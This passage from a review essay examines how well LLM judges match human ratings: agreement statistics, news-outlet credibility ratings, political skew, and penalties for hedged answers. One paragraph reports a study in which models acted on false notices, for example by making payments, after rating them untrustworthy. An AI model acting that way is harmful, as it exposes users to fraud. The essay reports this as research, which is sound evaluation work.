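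The judge's ranking of the five models had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. Of the 120 possible orders, 21 would match the human ranking at least that well, so this result could easily be luck ($p=.28$). Han, Shin and colleagues suggest using the judge to rule out weak models, because the judge and the human raters placed the same two models at the bottom. A random ranking would also place those two at the bottom one time in ten.

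They also report that the judge's coherence score best matched overall human ratings, at 0.67. But the judge gave 59 of the 60 sampled sentences the top coherence score. Four of the five models averaged between 4.994 and 5 on this measure, so most of the ranking depended on differences of a few thousandths of a point.

Large disagreements about individual sentences show how a judge and its human raters can use different standards. In one excerpt, an interviewer exclaims that something is "a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People rated this 4.89 out of 5, while the judge gave it a 2 for faithfulness, on the grounds that it added information the speaker had not stated. When another speaker said little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. People rated that 2.22, and the judge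 gave it a 5 for faithfulness. If errors like these were equally common in both directions, they would cancel out in the averages and make the judge look accurate.

### Why "within one point" can mislead

Some validations report how far a judge's scores are from human scores, or how often the two are within one point. These figures mean little unless the reader also knows how spread out the human scores are.

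In the interview study, the judge scored all five models higher than the human raters did, by an average of 0.91 points on a five-point scale. This is a large error, because the human averages for the models all lay between 3.48 and 4.05. Giving every model a score of 3.77 would have produced an average error of only 0.19.

The same calculation works for single texts. If human scores roughly follow a bell curve, a grader that always gives the human mean performs as follows.

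| Standard deviation of human scores | Average error | Share within one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 95% |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 82% |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 68% |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 58% |

A judge that is within one point of the human score 95% of the time may be very good, or it may not be distinguishing between texts at all. A grader that gives every text the same middle score will be within one point even more often when the human ratings are whole numbers, because many of them are exactly one point away. The mean and standard deviation that Kanaan and colleagues report imply that a grader that answered 3 for every text would have matched between 59% and 79% of the individual ratings to within one point.

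The measure can also make a judge look worse than it is. A judge that scores every text 1.2 points above the human rating is never within one point of it, but it ranks the texts in the same order as the human ratings do, and subtracting 1.2 from each score removes its error.

Forecasting researchers face the same problem and handle it by scoring simple alternatives on the same questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict real events listed on a betting market. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.184, which is clearly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but about the same as the 0.187 from the market's own prices. Yang and colleagues argue that raw scores are misleading without such a baseline,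 partly because events become easier to predict as they approach. The equivalents for an LLM judge would be a grader that ignores the text and an additional human rater.

### Is agreement with people the right test?

Chehbouni and colleagues raise doubts about human scores. Another objection is that a modest correlation with a few raters often establishes only face validity, which means that a judge's scores look sensible on inspection. More evidence would be needed to show that the scores measure credibility and not something that usually accompanies it, such as fluent writing.

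In the main experiment by Contreras, the 25 models described their own behaviour in a questionnaire. Their answers were extremely consistent, with reliabilities of at least 0.93, but correlated with human ratings of the same traits at only 0.09 on average. A reliable measure can therefore still fail to match human ratings. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated with the LLM judges' ratings at 0.53 and with people's at 0.18. That difference is barely significant ($p=.04$, without correction for testing several traits), but it is a reason not to validate a judge against other LLMs alone.

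A tougher test is whether a credibility rating predicts what someone does with the text. LLMs' ratings don't reliably predict even the models' own actions. In the main experiment of *Beyond Belief*, five models rated false notices for credibility and then received a request to act on them, for example by making a payment. The models acted on between 27% and 99% of the notices they had just rated as untrustworthy, though for four of the five, a higher rating made action more likely. Human readers' stated trust can similarly differ from how much they rely on a text.

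The usual reply to criticism of human scores is that a judge's agreement with people should be compared with people's agreement with each other. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of noise, because evaluators shouldn't expect a judge to reach a correlation of 0.9 when two readers reach only 0.44. The comparison can still show that a judge does poorly, as in *Beyond Belief*, where the judge agreed with the human ratings less than a third rater did.

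Agreement between people is a weaker benchmark for validity, since it can't expose a bias that the judge shares with them. How much people agree also depends on their training. The annotators in *Judge's Verdict* reached a kappa of 0.80 after training on a common standard, but training readers to agree about credibility would make them a poor guide to how untrained readers respond. When people agree very little, the benchmark is too easy to meet. If two readers' ratings correlated at 0.1, a judge could match that level of agreement while predicting almost nothing about how anyone would rate a particular text.

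## Do judges rate news sources as experts and ordinary readers do?

LLM judges agree more with professional raters than with ordinary readers about which news outlets to trust. Most of this evidence concerns whole outlets, not single texts, so a judge may be recognising an outlet's name and repeating its reputation without assessing anything the outlet has published.

### Agreement with professional raters

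Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They gave no examples and did not define "reliable". The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, whose reviewers assess news sites for editorial standards, transparency and accuracy. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

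The models marked 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets as unreliable. They did worse on the reliable outlets, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Some of their success with unreliable outlets may therefore come from strictness, since a model that readily rejects outlets will catch most of the unreliable ones even if it is poor at distinguishing them from reliable ones. Loru and colleagues also point out that a homepage may not show everything NewsGuard checks, such as who owns an outlet and how it corrects errors.

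Ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), another organisation that rates news sites, were also available for 916 of the outlets. The models often matched more than 90% of its ratings for outlets of low or high credibility. Of the outlets MBFC rated medium, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. A yes-or-no question about reliability has no correct answer for a medium outlet, so these figures mostly show that the models set different thresholds for calling an outlet reliable.

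A numerical scale avoids this problem. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked models to rate the credibility of news sites from 0 to 1, given only each site's domain name, such as reuters.com. The 2025 version of the study covers 7,523 sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with expert ratings and 0.79 with each other.

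The models therefore have a lot in common that the experts don't share, which limits what an evaluator can gain by averaging several judges. If $r$ is each model's correlation with experts and $\rho$ the correlation between models, the average of $k$ models should correlate with experts at about

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}=\frac{0.50\times\sqrt{9}}{\sqrt{1+8\times 0.79}}\approx 0.55,$$

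which is barely better than one model alone. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because they learned from similar descriptions of the same outlets.

### Ordinary readers given the same task

To compare models with ordinary readers, Loru and colleagues recruited 50 Italian speakers with no training in assessing credibility. Before seeing any outlet, each participant chose five of six criteria and ranked them by importance. They then browsed six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each, scored each site on their five criteria and said whether it was reliable. The session took 15 to 20 minutes.

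Agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web page downloader, followed the same steps. All ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One agent chose and ranked the criteria, two fetched the homepage and up to two articles, five scored one criterion each, and another gave the verdict. The participants rated 37 outlets in total, but some sites blocked the agents, leaving 27 for the comparison.

Both people and agents nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents consistently put transparency about ownership in their top three, as a professional fact-checker might, while people rarely chose it and often ranked it last when they did. People gave manipulative language and professional writing more weight than the agents did. The other two criteria were whether a site names its authors and whether it offers diverse perspectives.

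People's rankings also varied more than the agents' did, but this compares 50 different people with repeated runs of one model. A single person asked 50 times would probably give fairly uniform rankings too.

Participants were about equally likely to call an outlet reliable whether NewsGuard rated it reliable or unreliable. The agents identified every outlet that NewsGuard rated unreliable but did poorly on the reliable ones. They also called 77% of the outlets that participants considered reliable unreliable. Loru and colleagues report that people and agents agreed strongly on unreliable outlets, but agents this strict would agree with almost anyone's list of unreliable outlets.

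These results come from one model and 27 outlets in one language, so the percentages are rough. The task also differed slightly, because people could click anywhere on a site while the agents saw only the homepage and at most two articles. The agents could have marked down an outlet for not naming its owner, a criterion they considered important, when the name was on another page.

Still, a judge that agrees with professional ratings can evidently predict untrained readers' ratings poorly, so an evaluator who validates one against NewsGuard learns little about which outlets people trust.

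### Do models match verdicts through word associations?

Loru and colleagues argue that models reach verdicts similar to experts' by relying on word associations and statistical patterns from training instead of reasoning about the content. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later paper, uses the term more broadly for a situation where plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel they know something without having done the work of judging it.

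The researchers make this claim more cautiously in some places than in others. In the abstract they write that models "may rely" on such associations, but in the conclusions they say without qualification that models do. One of the researchers wrote in Scientific American, "Where a human judges, a model correlates." Sapienza University's press statement about the study, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, also presents the use of lexical associations instead of critical reasoning as a finding.

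Much of the evidence comes from keywords. With each rating, the models listed words that justified it, homepage words that had supposedly decided it, and words that summarised the page. Loru and colleagues ranked the words in each list by frequency for reliable and unreliable outlets. The justifications for reliable outlets often mentioned neutrality, transparency and factual reporting, while those for unreliable outlets mentioned misinformation, conspiracy and bias. Among the homepage words, "local news" was common for reliable outlets, and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable ones. The summary words for the two groups overlapped much more, which suggests that both kinds of outlet cover similar topics.

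These lists show how the models explained their verdicts, but the words listed may not have determined those verdicts. A model that had recognised an outlet by name could still pick out "deep state" when asked for a decisive word. A few words dominated each list, which the researchers note is normal in any natural language. A fact-checker asked to justify a low rating might well write "misinformation" too. The participants in the Italian experiment did not list keywords, so there is no human list to compare with the models' lists.

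*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models weigh sources, centres on the point that a model can identify a relevant feature without that feature controlling its judgment. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), for example, all six models criticised a claim with impossible statistics when asked to review it alone. When the same claim appeared among four sources, a model could question the statistics in its written reasoning and still endorse the source.

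People's stated reasons have the same weakness. The Italian participants ranked their criteria before they saw any sites, so the rankings show what they thought should matter. Both the participants and the model ranked factual accuracy first, but Loru and colleagues suggest that the people were probably reasoning about content, while the model was reproducing patterns from its training. The rankings can't support that distinction. The participants' verdicts were also unrelated to NewsGuard's, so they give little sign that the participants reasoned successfully about accuracy.

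Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers removed the homepage and gave the models only a web address. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Gemini's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. For comparison, putting every outlet in the same category would give an F1 of 0.65 or 0.68 for that category.

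This shows that the models often didn't need the page. They may still have used it when they had it, since the name and the text could lead to the same rating. A model that rates an outlet correctly from its address alone is probably recalling the outlet's reputation, as people do with newspapers they know, rather than relying on word association. To test whether particular words matter, an experimenter would have to change those words on a page while keeping its claims and the outlet's name the same.

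### Recognising a name and judging a text

The reverse experiment, which keeps the text fixed and changes the outlet's name, shows how much the name can matter. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) made screenshots of six neutral news articles and changed only the outlet named at the top. They asked models that can read images whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source, and measured the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, the average was +6.32 (a probability of about 99.8%) with the *New York Times* as the outlet and −4.59 (about 1%) with the *National Enquirer*.

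Across the eight outlets tested, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with MBFC's, but with so few outlets the uncertainty range is 0.26 to 1. The model also made clear errors, such as giving the *Daily Mail* +1.48, or about 81%, when MBFC gives it a low rating.

Liao and Cao also wrote well-sourced and suspicious versions of the same articles. A suspicious article under a trusted name still scored +1.58, or about 83%. They describe this as the name overriding the evidence, but they asked about the source, and one bad article is a weak reason to call the *New York Times* untrustworthy. Some of this deference is therefore sensible. It would be a more serious fault in a judge asked whether the article was credible. They did not show the screenshots to human readers, so it is unknown whether an outlet's name affects the model more than it affects people.

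A model can't rate an outlet from memory if it doesn't know the outlet. Yang and Menczer told models to return −1 for unfamiliar sites. Larger models did this more often, while smaller ones made more errors. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. A judge that relies on the address would then rate the wrong organisation, though reading the page could prevent this mistake.

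Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, tried to rate outlets without using their names. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 outlets and had Llama 3.3 check each article against Google search results and label it factual, mixed or misleading. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no rules, then used each outlet's label counts to predict its five-level MBFC rating for factual reporting. It was right for 90% of outlets, or 95% when recent articles counted for more. An older method that relies heavily on information about outlets from a model's training was right for 85%, and most of its errors were on 30 outlets that had appeared after the model's release.

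The outlet's name is therefore not needed to match expert ratings. In a check on 60 outlets whose articles were too new to be in Llama 3.3's training data, the model could not identify the outlet from the text. But this system had more help than an ordinary LLM judge, because it could look up claims and the decision tree had learned from MBFC's own ratings how to turn article labels into an outlet rating. An LLM judge with only the article might do considerably worse.

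### Which readers do the ratings resemble?

Ordinary readers disagree about news outlets, especially in the United States. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compares ratings from three open models with those of MBFC's experts and with surveys that report results by political camp. The models rated 27 American and 20 German outlets from their names alone, in two languages and two wordings, with ten repeats of each prompt. The table gives rank correlations between credibility ratings of the American outlets.

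| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

All three models' ratings matched Democrats' more than any other political group's, but not closely. The study marks the correlations with Democrats as statistically significant, but none reaches the roughly 0.47 needed to pass the study's own corrected threshold with only 27 outlets.

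The table also contains a puzzle. If a model correlates with experts at $r_{ME}$ and experts correlate with Independents at $r_{EI}$, then over the same outlets the model's correlation with Independents cannot be lower than

$$r_{ME}\,r_{EI}-\sqrt{(1-r_{ME}^2)(1-r_{EI}^2)}.$$

For Mixtral this minimum is about 0.3, yet the reported figure is 0.08. Unless the table contains an error, the models probably gave more than one set of ratings. Wenzel Neves and colleagues adapted their prompts to the scale of each set of human ratings, so the models rated factual reporting for the comparison with experts and trustworthiness for the comparison with the American public. If the models did give separate ratings, their rankings differed greatly between the two questions, and a judge validated on one question may not work for the other.

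The German results were more mixed. Among the four left-right camps, Mixtral (0.80) and GPT-OSS (0.68) were closest to the "conservative left", while Llama was closest to the "liberal right" (0.57). The survey also grouped people by their attitude to mainstream media, and Mixtral and Llama were slightly closer to people critical of it than to any of the four camps. With 20 outlets, many of these differences are too small to mean much.

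Agreement with experts was high in both countries, from 0.80 to 0.93, compared with the average of 0.50 that Yang and Menczer found. The newer study used well-known outlets and averaged many answers for each, which may account for part of the gap. Some of the models may also have memorised the expert ratings. GPT-OSS named MBFC or AllSides, another ratings organisation, in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama did so in 0.04%. Mixtral never named either, but a model can use a memorised rating without citing it.

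### Political skew and assigned identities

Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may look left-leaning only because they agree with experts, whose ratings are closer to those of left-leaning readers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Loru and colleagues found a skew even after taking expert ratings into account. They drew equal samples of outlets from each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard rating. Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers suggest that the models may confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar language, because extreme rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in training data. They do not think the models have partisan preferences. Alternatively, the right-leaning outlets in the reliable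 group may have been closer to NewsGuard's cut-off.

Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating for each of 2,683 outlets with a known American partisan audience. Seven of the nine models rated left-leaning outlets significantly higher, relative to experts, than right-leaning ones. But left-leaning outlets in the data also tended to have higher expert ratings, so a model with no political preference could rank every outlet as experts did and still show a left-leaning skew if it spread its scores more widely. For example, if experts gave left-leaning outlets 0.8 on average and right-leaning ones 0.4, such a model might give them 0.85 and 0.35, rating the left-leaning outlets higher than experts did and the right-leaning ones lower.

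Changing the model's assigned identity helps check this, since the outlets and expert ratings stay the same. When Yang and Menczer told the models to identify as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning outlets. When told to identify as Democrats, all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones. As Independents, five models showed no significant skew and the other four showed a weaker skew to the left. The Independent ratings also agreed with experts better than the default ratings did, so at least some of the default skew seems to be political and avoidable.

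Yang and Menczer show that giving a judge a Republican identity moves its ratings in the expected direction. They compared these ratings with those of experts, not actual Republicans, so they don't show that the ratings move by the right amount to predict how Republicans will rate an outlet. A judge could easily exaggerate the difference between the parties, and checking for this would require ratings from real members of each party.

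## Do judges penalise hedged answers more than people do?

Some LLM judges reject correct answers because they contain a hedge, while people grading the same answers hardly react to hedges. But in that comparison both the judges and the people had a reference answer, which readers usually don't have. Readers without one trust hedged answers a little less, as Kim and colleagues found with medical questions. No study seems to have measured how hedges affect both these readers and LLM judges on the same texts.

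### Adding hedges to answers already marked right or wrong

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) were apparently the first to test this directly, in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* They built a set of test cases called EMBER, which has two parts. The first has 2,000 trivia-style questions, each with a reference answer and an answer generated by GPT-4 or Bing's chatbot. People had already marked the generated answers right or wrong (about 85% were right), and the judge has to say whether each one is correct. The second part has 823 instructions, such as converting five seconds to milliseconds, each with a right and a wrong response, and the judge has to pick the right one.

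GPT-4o then inserted hedges and confidence markers without changing the rest of the answer. It used the 20 hedges and 20 confidence markers that *Relying on the Unreliable* had found to be most common in LLM output, and used the more common ones more often. Each trivia answer had a plain, a confident and a hedged version, and each pair of responses appeared in all nine combinations of these styles. The researchers checked the results and edited about 2% of the answers and 4% of the responses by hand. Judges saw each pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

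Lee and colleagues used two measures. One is the change in accuracy between the plain version and the version with a marker. The other is the verdict switch rate (VSR), the share of items on which the marker changed the judge's verdict at all. If $C2I$ is the share of items that the judge got right without the marker and wrong with it, and $I2C$ is the share that went the other way, then

$$\mathrm{VSR}=C2I+I2C,\qquad \Delta\mathrm{Acc}=I2C-C2I.$$

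A judge's accuracy can change little even when many of its verdicts switch. When Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, compared two responses that each contained a hedge instead of two plain ones, its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, but 22.1% of its verdicts switched. The VSR, which measures these switches, has no noise floor like the one Lukassen and colleagues used, so some of the switches may be random variation between runs.

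The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted as correct. An ideal grader would accept every right answer and no wrong ones, whatever the wording.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, confident | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, confident | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 11.4 |
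| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 23.8 |

Adding a hedge lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of right answers by 19 percentage points and of wrong answers by 6.5 points, so it became stricter and worse at telling the two apart. The penalty was smaller for Bing's answers, where acceptance of right answers fell from 88.9% to 82.3%. Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models resist markers better, but note that GPT-4o remained vulnerable to hedges. GPT-4o penalised hedges far more here than GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, so a judge's general ability doesn't reliably predict how much it will penalise them.

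GPT-4 Turbo seems to penalise hedged answers as the other judges do, though less than most. Lee and colleagues describe it as an exception that preferred answers with markers, and their main results show its accuracy on GPT-4's right answers rising from 86.5% to 88.5% with hedges. But those results almost certainly swap this judge's columns for right and wrong answers. Combining the paper's separate figures for the two sources of questions gives 91.7% for plain right answers, 91.4% for confident ones and 88.5% for hedged ones. The main results list exactly these figures for wrong answers. The table above uses the corrected order.

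All five judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, were less likely to choose a response when it had a confidence marker than when it was plain, and even less likely when it had a hedge. GPT-4o picked the right response 93.3% of the time when both were plain, 88.3% when the right one had a hedge and 96.2% when the wrong one did. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%, so it chose the wrong response more often than the right one when the right one had a hedge.

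Each of these pairs has one clearly better response, which limits how much a hedge can change the verdict. Lee and colleagues also had Llama-3-70B compare a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model on instructions where both, one or neither might be right. The stronger model won 58.6% of comparisons when neither model's responses contained hedges and 22.8% when only its own did. This 36-point drop is more than double the 16.5 points that the same judge lost when the right response in a pair was hedged. Much of the difference arises because the two models were more evenly matched than the responses in the pairs. Hedging cut the stronger model's odds of winning to about a fifth of what they had been, compared with about a third for the right response in the pairs. A developer comparing two similar chatbots would also have a close contest, although few chatbots hedge every response.

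Some of the hedges may have changed an answer's meaning as well as its tone. "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" and "I don't know" together made up about 21% of the list by frequency. The first and last sound like refusals, and "seems unlikely" can reverse a claim. These three phrases could account for nearly all of GPT-4o's 19-point penalty, but not for Llama-3-8B's 47-point penalty. Lee and colleagues don't report results by phrase.

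Asking a judge to reason before its verdict did not reliably reduce the penalty for hedging. When Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B write out its reasoning first, its penalty for a hedge in the correct response of a pair fell from 16.5 points to 7.7, but its penalty for hedges in GPT-4's correct trivia answers rose from 3.0 points to 13.6. The researchers say that this kind of prompt makes judges more robust, but that is true only of the pairs. Many current judges reason before they answer by default, and they may still penalise hedged answers.

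### People grading the same answers

Lee and colleagues then gave 100 of the trivia answers to nine people. Three graded the plain versions, three the confident ones and three the hedged ones. All had the reference answers and were told not to look anything up. The table compares their accuracy with the judges' accuracy on all 2,000 items, which include right and wrong answers from both chatbots in their actual proportions.

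| Grader | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (100 items) | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88.0% | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o | 89.6% | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.6% | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.9% |

The human difference of 0.3 points is one verdict out of 300. Lee and colleagues conclude that people are not biased against hedges and LLM judges are. This seems right for Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o. But with only 300 verdicts per version, the human difference is uncertain by roughly five points in either direction. The other three judges lost 2.5 points or less, so nine people are too few to show that those judges differ from people.

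Overall accuracy can also hide a change in strictness. If a hedge made people $d$ points less likely to accept any answer, they would lose $d$ points on the right answers and gain $d$ on the wrong ones. With about 85% of the answers right, their accuracy would change by only

$$-0.85d+0.15d=-0.7d.$$

With a five-point uncertainty in accuracy, the human penalty could therefore be around eight points, which is still smaller than GPT-4o's average penalty of about 12 points across all the answers. The three people who graded hedged versions agreed with each other somewhat less than those who graded plain ones (a kappa of 0.676 compared with 0.786), so hedges may have affected some individuals' grades without changing the average.

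Doubtful labels may be one reason people scored only 87% with the reference answer in front of them. In an example that Lee and colleagues print, the question is who plays a character's boyfriend in a television series. The reference answer is "Rick", which is the boyfriend's name and not an actor's. The answer being judged gives the boyfriend's name as Rick Lincoln and also names an actor, but it is labelled wrong. Errors like this lower everyone's accuracy equally and shouldn't affect the comparison between versions.

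A more important limit is that people and judges were both checking whether an answer matched a reference, and anyone who can do that has little reason to consider how sure the answer sounds. The result therefore measures $\Delta_H$ for grading correctness and doesn't test trust. People in the medical experiment, who had no reference, were less confident in answers when some of them had first-person hedges. If an evaluator tuned a credibility judge to match EMBER's human result, the judge would no longer react to hedges at all and would overestimate how much readers trust hedged answers.

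GPT-4o's penalty for hedging is a fault in a grader, but it might make GPT-4o a better predictor of people's trust than a judge with no penalty. That depends on how large the effect is in GPT-4o and in people. The two sizes can't be compared from these experiments, because one reports the share of answers that a judge accepted and the other reports people's ratings of different answers on a five-point scale.

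### Do judges prefer confident prose?

EMBER suggests that LLM judges favour plain answers most, then confident ones, then hedged ones. This contradicts the common claim that they reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists as a known bias. Confidence markers mostly made judges stricter on wrong answers, where rewarding confidence would do the most damage. GPT-4o accepted 16.7% of GPT-4's wrong answers with a confidence marker and 17.9% without one. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 38.4% and 53.2%. Human readers seem to respond in the opposite way, since Hosking and colleagues found that they miss more errors in assertive writing, though those readers had no reference answer.

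A plain answer to a trivia question already sounds confident. The phrase "I am certain that" adds nothing and draws attention to the possibility of error, which may be why it lowers acceptance slightly. An assertive tone throughout a longer text could well have a different effect.

Much of the evidence that LLM judges reward confidence compares confident texts with hedged ones, so it can't separate a reward for confidence from a penalty for hedging. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), LLMs scored job interview answers. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and every model preferred the confident ones. EMBER's judges also preferred confident answers to hedged ones, but they preferred plain answers to both. The interview result therefore doesn't show whether those LLMs would rank confident answers above or below plain ones.

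The test with the newest judges has a similar problem. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a more confident and a less confident style, with instructions to keep the claims and evidence the same. Six LLMs, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed the versions one at a time and gave each an overall score from 1 to 10. The confident style had a strong and consistent advantage across the models. Whether the writing was typical of native or non-native English speakers made much less difference.

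The paper describes its main result as a reward for confident rhetoric, but the confident versions were much closer to the originals than the hedged versions were. The table gives the number of each kind of phrase per 1,000 words.

| Version | Confidence markers | Hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Confident | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Hedged | 0.7 | 13.6 |

The hedged version has about nine times as many hedges as the original, while the confident version has only 1.3 more confidence markers per 1,000 words. Most of the gap between their scores could therefore be a penalty for hedging, as EMBER would suggest. Separating that penalty from a reward for confidence would require comparing each version's score with the original paper's.

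It is also harder to hedge a research paper than a trivia answer without changing what it claims. On an automatic 0-to-1 measure of factual consistency with the original, the hedged versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. Deleting the hedges and confidence markers raised the hedged versions' score to 0.935, so the added phrases explain some of the shortfall but not all of it. In one sample rewrite, a method that works "while preserving" the research content becomes one that works "while seeking to preserve" it. A reviewer could reasonably score the second version lower, because it claims only an attempt. Still, wording affected all six of the current models in this comparison, so the sensitivity in EMBER is unlikely to have been peculiar to models from 2024.

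Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) provide better evidence that judges reward an assertive tone in *Faithful or Fabricated?* They had judges choose the better of two summaries of a document, then rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone and asked again. Most of their experiments used two paraphrases from the same LLM, so the summaries differed little in quality. When two people compared 100 of the original pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

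Tapwal and colleagues used four measures:

- The directed shift is the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary that received the cue, or zero if that share fell.
- Outcome anchoring is the directed shift divided by all the movement between verdicts, including movement to the other summary and to a tie.
- Explanation drift is how much the judge's written explanation changed on items where its verdict stayed the same. It equals $(1-\cos(x,y))/2$, where $x$ and $y$ are numerical representations of the two explanations, so identical ones score 0.
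- Cue alignment is the share of explanations whose wording fits the cue.

With an ordinary prompt, the directed shift was 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge, and outcome anchoring was 0.35 to 0.65. Explanation drift was 0.13 to 0.18, and 48% to 67% of explanations fitted the cue. Asking the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding increased the shift slightly, to 8 to 14 points. Outcome anchoring rose to between 0.90 and 0.96, which means that nearly all of this fairly small movement went towards the confident summary. A third prompt, which made judges write down evidence before scoring, kept the shift to 2 points or less.

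These results suggest that a judge can favour an assertive answer over a plain one when it has almost no other basis for choosing, but the evidence is rather limited. The five judges were open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than those most evaluators would use today. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller shifts may be noise. The two human annotators were not asked about the assertive versions, so it is unclear whether people would have shifted in the same direction.

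*Style over Substance?* used only LLM reviewers, and no 2025 or 2026 test of LLM judges seems to have had people rate the same plain, confident and hedged texts for credibility. The nine graders in EMBER therefore remain the main direct human comparison for this cue.

### Is a hedge evidence that an answer is wrong?

One defence of the penalty is that hedging carries information. If writers hedge more when they are wrong, a hedged answer really is less likely to be right, and a judge that ignored this would be throwing evidence away. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are correct, and it hedges 20% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then

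$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{hedged})=\frac{0.7\times0.2}{0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.4}\approx0.54,$$

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{unhedged})=\frac{0.7\times0.8}{0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.6}\approx0.76.$$

A judge that knows nothing else about the two answers should trust the hedged one less, by 22 percentage points.

This reasoning justifies a much smaller penalty once the judge can check the answer. In the example, hedges are twice as common on wrong answers as on right ones, so a hedge halves the odds that an answer is correct. That lowers a 50% probability of being correct to 33%, but a 90% probability only to about 82%, and a 99% probability only to 98%. A judge with a reference answer should usually be near the top of this range, where a hedge makes almost no difference.

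EMBER's judges had the reference answer. A hedge that halves the odds that an answer is correct could change a judge's "yes" to a "no" only if the judge had been between 50% and 67% sure of the answer. For this to explain GPT-4o's extra rejections, it must have been that unsure about roughly a fifth of the right answers it had accepted, which is hard to believe given the reference. Phrases such as "I don't know" might justify a bigger update, but even then the judge could see that the correct answer followed.

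The defence also doesn't easily explain how the judges treated confidence markers. If hedges suggest that an answer is wrong, confidence markers should suggest that it is right, and a judge using this kind of evidence would rate confident answers above plain ones. EMBER's judges mostly rated confident answers lower. If chatbots express certainty just as often when they are wrong, a judge would have reason to ignore the markers, but that would not explain why the markers lowered acceptance.

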